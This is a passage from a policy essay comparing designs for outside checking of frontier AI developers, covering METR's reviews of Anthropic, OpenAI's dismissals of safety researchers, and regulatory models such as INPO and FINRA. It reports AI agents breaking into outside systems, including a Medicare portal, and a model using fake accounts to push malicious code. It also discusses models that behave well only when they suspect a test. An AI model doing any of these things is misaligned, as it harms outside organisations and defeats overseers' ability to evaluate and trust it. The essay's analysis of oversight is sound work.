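Specialists also have to run the tests safely. The same outside partner built the misconfigured tests behind all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Even the UK AI Security Institute had trouble when it gave Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also used fake accounts to press a real software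 developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A checker can affect a release only if it finishes its review beforehand. The president's June order asks developers for 30 days. METR published a review on 20 October 2026 of a risk report that described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 97 days earlier. A review that slow cannot delay the release of the models it covers, though it can still improve the next model's safeguards.

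The hardest requirement is a method that still works when the model suspects a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until it is over. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and the British institute investigated separately. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they had recognised the tests.

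A model may behave well in a test because it usually behaves well or because it suspects it is being tested. To tell these apart, a checker could change the details that make a situation look like a test, look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal workings, or compare its test behaviour with its ordinary use. All of these require more access than a customer has. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, so Claude may have attacked real systems partly because it thought they were fake.

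### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit at AAL-1, the lowest, can mainly describe the properties of one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and covers the risks of the company as a whole. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out deception as well as honest mistakes.

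Suppose a developer claims that no employee can copy a model's weights without approval from two managers. An AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and ask the security team about it. An AAL-2 auditor might also examine the access logs and interview engineers outside that team. An auditor aiming for AAL-4 would have to consider that the company might have altered the logs or coached the engineers, and would need evidence the company could not fake.

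Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internal workings, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, its records of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company will not show outsiders, but the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

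A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1, then the best existing practice, as the starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described even AAL-3 as not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for evaluators that would gain from a larger audit market, but the paper still placed their field's best work at the lowest level.

At least one company has since given outside evaluators more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This probably brings parts of METR's work close to AAL-2. A full AAL-2 audit would cover much more, including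 information security, misuse by customers and harms such as addiction to chatbots.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public evidence of what a private checker can learn. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, from very low to low. METR published its review of that estimate in October, after the embedded team had started work, but the review did not draw on the team's access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

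Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A judgment that depends on limited abilities loses value with each stronger model, which is why Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

Jurkovic and colleagues were harsher about the evidence. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither.

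METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the company on this evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, supported Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer with no tests of its own could only have accepted or rejected Anthropic's argument.

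METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding is more useful than a simple pass because an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

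When METR got greater access, it could show others less of its evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. But researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts who might have helped cannot see it.

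Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes further than the science supports. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the tests. Financial auditors can apply rules tested over decades, but frontier evaluators have to use judgement, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot examine. Her argument counts against asking for a simple certificate now, but much less against giving outsiders more access, which they need to develop the methods.

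Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only the authority there that the company lets it keep. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR has published criticisms that a friendly reviewer might have kept quiet, which is some evidence of independence. But in all of these reviews it accepted the company's conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that the risk was high.

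### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator learns depends on employees' willingness to explain things. OpenAI brought METR in to investigate how its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

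A week later, OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". An investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and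 urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not described the information or the policies, and the researchers have an interest in presenting the dismissals as retaliation. Either way, the dismissals damage outside checking, because an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR will probably check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions, and then answer cautiously. Under either design, a written rule about what staff may tell the checker, agreed before the work starts, would protect honest employees better than a general promise of openness.

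### Rivals and outsiders

Competitors' staff would understand a developer's methods best. An engineer who trains similar models at Google might notice within an hour that a training shortcut at OpenAI tends to teach models to cheat, because the same thing happened at Google. INPO's teams benefit from this kind of experience when utilities lend staff to inspect one another's plants.

Trade secrets would limit such a visit. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a team of rivals would learn little without it. Peer review would work better on subjects with little commercial value, such as how to contain a model during a hacking test. Every developer would benefit if one of them explained how a configuration error had connected its tests to the internet.

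Outside verifiers pose less of a commercial threat, but they can see only what the developer allows and must protect what they are shown. In March 2026, attackers stole METR's key for paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small non-profit that held the secrets of several frontier developers would attract much more capable attackers.

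Outsiders can compare companies in a way that no developer can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. They probably would not have opened their records to one another so readily. An engineer at a rival company might understand any one of them better, but METR could see whether a weakness at one company also existed at the other three.

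### Whether enough evaluators exist for a market

Money is no longer the main obstacle for the best-known evaluator. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Hadfield and Clark expected such groups to raise much more once a government made verification compulsory, but METR did so before that happened. The commitments are about seven times CAISI's annual budget. At AVERI's planned cost per employee, they would fund roughly 150 person-years of work, enough for 50 people for three years. However, METR also intends to spend some of the money on research rather than inspections.

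People are scarcer. METR had at most 50 employees early in 2026, though it has probably grown since. Sending a team of six to each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 of those 50 people, leaving 14 for everything else, including testing new models and investigating incidents. A six-person team is also small for a company the size of Google.

Anthropic uses several kinds of evaluator, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture can hire much faster than a non-profit, and its ordinary consultants may do well at reviewing records or interviewing managers, but fewer people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

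A licensed market could therefore form more easily if each verifier covered one subject instead of a whole company. One verifier might hold a licence for biological risk and another for loss of control, while a large firm handled records and interviews and combined the findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar consortia for auditors that lack some of the necessary skills. But specialists would face little competition. If only one organisation could test for biological risk, every developer would have to hire it, and the government could not easily withdraw its licence.

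Licensing would also need experts of its own. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. An official who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one could be running tests instead. Accounting has many thousands of auditors and can spare some to check the rest, but a frontier AI licensing office with 20 competent specialists would be about as large as Apollo Research was in early 2026.

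### Pooling the experts

A common body could use the same people more efficiently. It could train one staff, build one secure site and write one set of tests, and inspectors would not have to learn a developer's systems from scratch each time that developer changed verifiers. The developers could easily afford such a body. Like FINRA, it could employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from rival companies. SAFA's founders have not yet decided whether it will test models, and a body that only wrote standards would do little to relieve the shortage.

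Pooling would also spread one team's mistakes across the whole industry. All four of Anthropic's break-ins came from a single partner's tests, and if every developer had used that partner, the same error could have exposed many more outside companies. A shared blind spot would be harder to notice than a break-in. If models learned to recognise some feature of the common body's tests, every developer's model could pass, and there would be no second set of results to raise doubts.

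The Mythos 5 investigations show how useful a second opinion can be. Without the British institute's investigation, the public would have had only Anthropic's explanation of why its newer models behaved better, and outsiders would not know that the question is open. Since the methods are so unsettled, at least two teams should judge each important model separately, even if they share computing power, secure offices and training. A common body could employ two such teams, or a government could license two verifiers and assign both to the same developer. Because there are so few specialists, either arrangement would probably have to start with the few models that could do the most harm.

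## Who sees the findings and who can act on them

A team can find a dangerous flaw in a model and change nothing if it tells only the developer's executives. Neither design in its basic form makes the findings public, and INPO's supporters think secrecy is one reason INPO works.

### Why INPO keeps its reports confidential

INPO's Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network gathers accounts of mishaps at nuclear plants, analyses them and sends the lessons to members. It relies on candid comments from plant employees. If an operator admits that the night shift skipped a valve check because the checklist took too long, other plants can shorten their checklists. An operator who expected a neighbour's lawyer to read the report might say only that the valve was in the wrong position.

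INPO also gave these reports to the NRC, on condition that the agency not share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The full D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the group by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992).

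The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. In 1974 the same court had decided that information was confidential if releasing it would probably make such information harder for the government to get in future, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1992 the judges kept this test for information that companies must hand over, but decided that information companies volunteer is confidential if the supplier would not customarily publish it. INPO's reports met this looser test. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Department of Justice.

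INPO's secrecy also mattered outside the courtroom. When INPO had already warned the industry about a problem, the NRC sometimes issued no notice of its own, to avoid duplication. The GAO counted about 12 such cases in two years. Because INPO, unlike the NRC, does not publish its notices, people living near the plants may not have heard about these problems, although operators did.

The candour argument justifies only part of INPO's secrecy. It supports protecting what employees say, but the grade INPO gives each plant does not reveal who spoke to the inspectors, and the reports in the court case described events, not grades. Supporters could answer that publishing grades would bring lawyers into the final briefing and make the chief executive dispute every sentence. That is probably true, but residents and legislators might accept a less frank briefing in exchange for knowing which plants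 did badly.

In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of errors from pilots and air traffic controllers, removes the names and publishes the results, a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. This would be harder in frontier AI, which has so few developers that readers could often guess which one a report described.

SAFA would be giving any findings to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) voluntarily, so the 1992 rule would let the government withhold them from the public. The government might still be able to withhold the reports if they were compulsory. The Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993) set out the two standards for federal agencies, with the stricter one for required information. But in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to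 show competitive harm. The government can now generally withhold information that a company keeps private and supplies under a promise of secrecy, even if the law required the company to supply it. Lawmakers who want the public to see an AI checker's findings therefore have to write that into the statute.

### What licensed verifiers have to report

California's legislators will learn from SB 813's annual reports how each verifier works, but not necessarily what it found in any model. Audit reports under the companion law, AB 1405, must list the problems found. Illinois lets two state agencies read the auditor's report, while the public gets a summary that the developer publishes.

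Developers would also decide what to redact under the plan for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Each company would publish reports on its models' risks, with "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks these categories could cover almost anything. The plan's annual outside audit would not solve this problem, because the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its report was complete. Khan suggests filing an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. Nobody had that job when Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, so Anthropic made the final decision.

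Access to a report matters most when the reader can act on it, as FINRA can by fining or suspending a firm. Under California's law, a developer may release a model that its verifier has refused to approve.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent running inside OpenAI broke into a website that provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government agency Services Australia runs the site. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and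 text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
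| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs. Four weeks later it emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability". The agency noticed the message almost 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox.

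Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI. According to its email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords. Services Australia's staff confirmed only that the vulnerability existed.

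According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called OpenAI's delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics. He also said the system had not been "in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with the agent running instructions on the server and leaving a file there. The public could see the discrepancy because OpenAI's email became public. A government taskforce will examine whether the breach was illegal.

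OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it had rated critical. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company took months to discover or disclose those two.

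### The same breach under each design

Nobody can know how another system would have handled the breach, so the comparison below is reasoning, not evidence. It assumes that OpenAI would still have found the breach on 12 August, and that each body already existed and worked as its planners intend.

| Design | Who would probably have learned, and when | What they could have ordered |
|---|---|---|
| INPO-style body | The body, soon after 12 August, then other developers through a confidential alert | Nothing binding; members and an insurer could have pressed OpenAI |
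| SAFA, as reported | SAFA, within whatever deadline its incident rules set | Nothing, on the powers reported so far |
| Compulsory licensed verifier | The verifier at its next check, up to six months later if checks are twice a year, then the licensing agency | The verifier could have refused approval; the agency could have started legal action if a law had been broken |
| Voluntary licensed verifier | The verifier, if OpenAI had hired one and told it | Nothing; the verifier could have refused approval |

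An INPO-style body would have been best at warning other developers. It could have described the breach to all of them within days, and each could have searched its own records for something similar. The warning would have been useful, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside companies. But Services Australia would not have been a member. The body might have told CAISI, which could have kept the report confidential, and someone would still have had to decide to tell the Australian government.

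SAFA's planned rules on incident reports could require a developer to tell the victim within, say, three days of discovery. If OpenAI had obeyed such a rule, the victim would have been told almost four weeks sooner. But OpenAI would have helped write the rule, and SAFA has announced no way to punish a developer for breaking it. OpenAI's security staff could still have cited a written deadline if managers wanted to wait. 李 reports that someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum takes a more sceptical view, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body mainly to answer public worry.

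Unlike INPO-style review and SAFA, compulsory verification would have involved a government agency, but its weakness is timing. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a verifier would check each large developer twice a year, so one that finished a check in early August might not have returned until February 2027. A verifier with staff permanently inside the company, like METR's team at Anthropic, could have heard within days, but its contract or the law would have had to let it tell the agency before its next report.

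A voluntary verifier would probably have done least. OpenAI could have declined to hire one, or hired one only to test whether its models could help make biological weapons. A verifier hired for that would have had no reason to read the logs of an agent researching medical spending. If it had found out anyway and its contract forbade disclosure, it could have resigned but not explained why.

These bodies would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed only if they had already made the company search its records more often. INPO monitors plants' operating data between visits, and an AI body or verifier could similarly have insisted on a weekly search for agents that had reached outside systems. This would have helped more than any reporting deadline, because more than half the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

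Periodic inspections are a poor way to learn of emergencies, so both designs need a separate duty to report incidents. That duty has to name a recipient who reads reports immediately and define which incidents count. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting critical cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of such an incident. A rule limited to severe harm might have excused OpenAI from reporting this breach, because the agent reached only aggregated statistics.

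Australian voters have the strongest complaint about the breach, but they could not replace SAFA's board or the officials who supervise a licensed verifier. American voters could replace those officials, but not the board. Australia's government can pass its own laws, and Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation the government may introduce in 2027.

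### The case for a public regulator

Some critics reject the choice between industry-owned peer review and private verifiers because they think both give private organisations work that belongs to the government. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, starts with the question of who decides when and how companies deploy AI models. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), he draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

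In *Fear Itself*, written for the same institute, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026) argues that AI companies are warning the public about their own technology at the same time as they ask for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power and democratic oversight instead, with workers and civil society taking part. Her critics could reply that fear after Three Mile Island produced a tough industry inspector, INPO. But the NRC also became stricter after the accident, so self-regulation did not replace public regulation of utilities.

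The public has had little part in the decisions made so far. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) contrasts the private meetings that produced the White House accord and SAFA with a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In another poll, 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation. The second poll supports Austin's case better. Private verifiers could apply independent standards, so support for such standards does not show that people want the government to do the checking.

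Hadfield and Clark share the concern that self-regulation escapes democratic control, but they would reply to Steele that in a regulatory market an elected government sets the required result. That answers him only where the government does set one, and SB 813 as enacted sets no official level of safety that California's voters could hold anyone to.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a more detailed plan for public control. It separates checking whether a developer follows its own published safety framework from judging whether that framework is good enough. Under ARI's plan, private verifiers could eventually help with the checking, but only the government would ever make the judgment.

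Government examiners would do all the checking at first, some of them in a permanent team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If enough good verifiers appeared, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would each examine every type of risk. Later, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Officials would still carry out some examinations and could compare their results with the verifiers'. This plan deals with several weaknesses of licensed verifiers but needs more specialists than any other plan.

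ARI's plan would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach promptly after finding it, if the breach counted as a safety incident. The regulator could then have opened a special examination. It could also issue an emergency order to halt a model's development or recall the model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. A court would uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A breach that exposed only aggregated statistics would probably not have met that test.

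ARI would publish each developer's safety framework and an annual report with combined figures, but developers' quarterly disclosures about how far AI is automating their research would stay confidential. Voters could therefore judge the regulator's overall performance, but not its handling of any one company's disclosures.

Anthropic also proposed giving the government the final decision on releases. In June 2026 it published a plan for testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Khan explains that the government could block a release that failed its tests, or reverse one that had already happened. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would require a test by CAISI before release but would not let CAISI stop it. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

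Khan's summary of the Anthropic plan covers who would decide but not what private assessors would do. The aviation model does not settle the assessors' role, because the FAA delegates much of its certification work. Anthropic's support for SB 813, and its view that licensed verifiers can test models directly, suggest it sees a role for them. A verifier is in a much stronger position if its report goes to an official with the power to stop a release than if it goes only to its client.

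By September, Anthropic was helping to plan SAFA, which would have no government official to make that decision. A company can reasonably build what it can while Congress hesitates, but Steele's worry still applies, because legislators may feel less need to create a public body once a private one is running.

### Speed, expertise and politics

Defenders of private checkers say agencies are slow. An agency that changes a binding rule generally has to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons, while FINRA can put a minor change into effect immediately. Khan thinks the slower process is worthwhile because open consultation makes it harder for the companies to shape the rules unnoticed. She also doubts that private inspection would be faster. There are only about five frontier developers, and a market of private assessors would have to start from almost nothing, so assessment by government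 staff could be quicker and more independent.

Expertise is a better argument for private bodies. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which proposes a FINRA-like organisation, points out that industry fees could pay staff market wages, without government salary limits. It accepts that the industry might capture such a body, but notes that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. A supervised body would at least give the government and outsiders a formal role.

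ARI thinks the government can overcome the pay problem by using the national laboratories' special hiring powers, and expects officials to run short of time before they run short of skill. Khan's list of what officials already have includes classified intelligence, knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. They lack access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own talent. The government could acquire these, but it also needs ways to share classified knowledge with the people testing models, and those barely exist. Private bodies therefore have an advantage in expertise today, but a determined government could reduce it.

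Political interference is the hardest objection for supporters of a public regulator to answer. An agency with legal power to block releases could block them for political reasons, or approve a dangerous model because the White House wanted to win the AI race. Critics can point to the conduct of the present administration, which, according to ARI, regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Austin describes President Trump threatening the companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development.

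Private ownership does not remove this danger. The White House accord approves regular meetings at which the companies set safety standards, and Austin reads this as a soft waiver of antitrust law. The day after the companies signed it, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, revealed an investigation into several of them. Days later he joined the president's AI task force. In Austin's view, the administration can approve cooperation it likes and threaten antitrust cases against cooperation it dislikes, such as an agreement to slow down. SAFA's founders would face that threat.

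Supervised self-regulation would also be vulnerable to government control. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took over decisions that self-regulatory bodies in finance used to make, partly through informal pressure. The essay defends some of this because such bodies can punish firms and exclude them from the market. A FINRA for AI might therefore begin as a private organisation loosely supervised by a government agency and end up doing what the agency wanted.

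Written criteria and quick access to a judge protect against political pressure better than private ownership does, because officials can pressure a private body by telephone without issuing an order that anyone could challenge in court. Under ARI's plan, Congress would define the grounds for an emergency order and name the officials who could issue one, and a developer that thought the order was political could challenge it in court within days.
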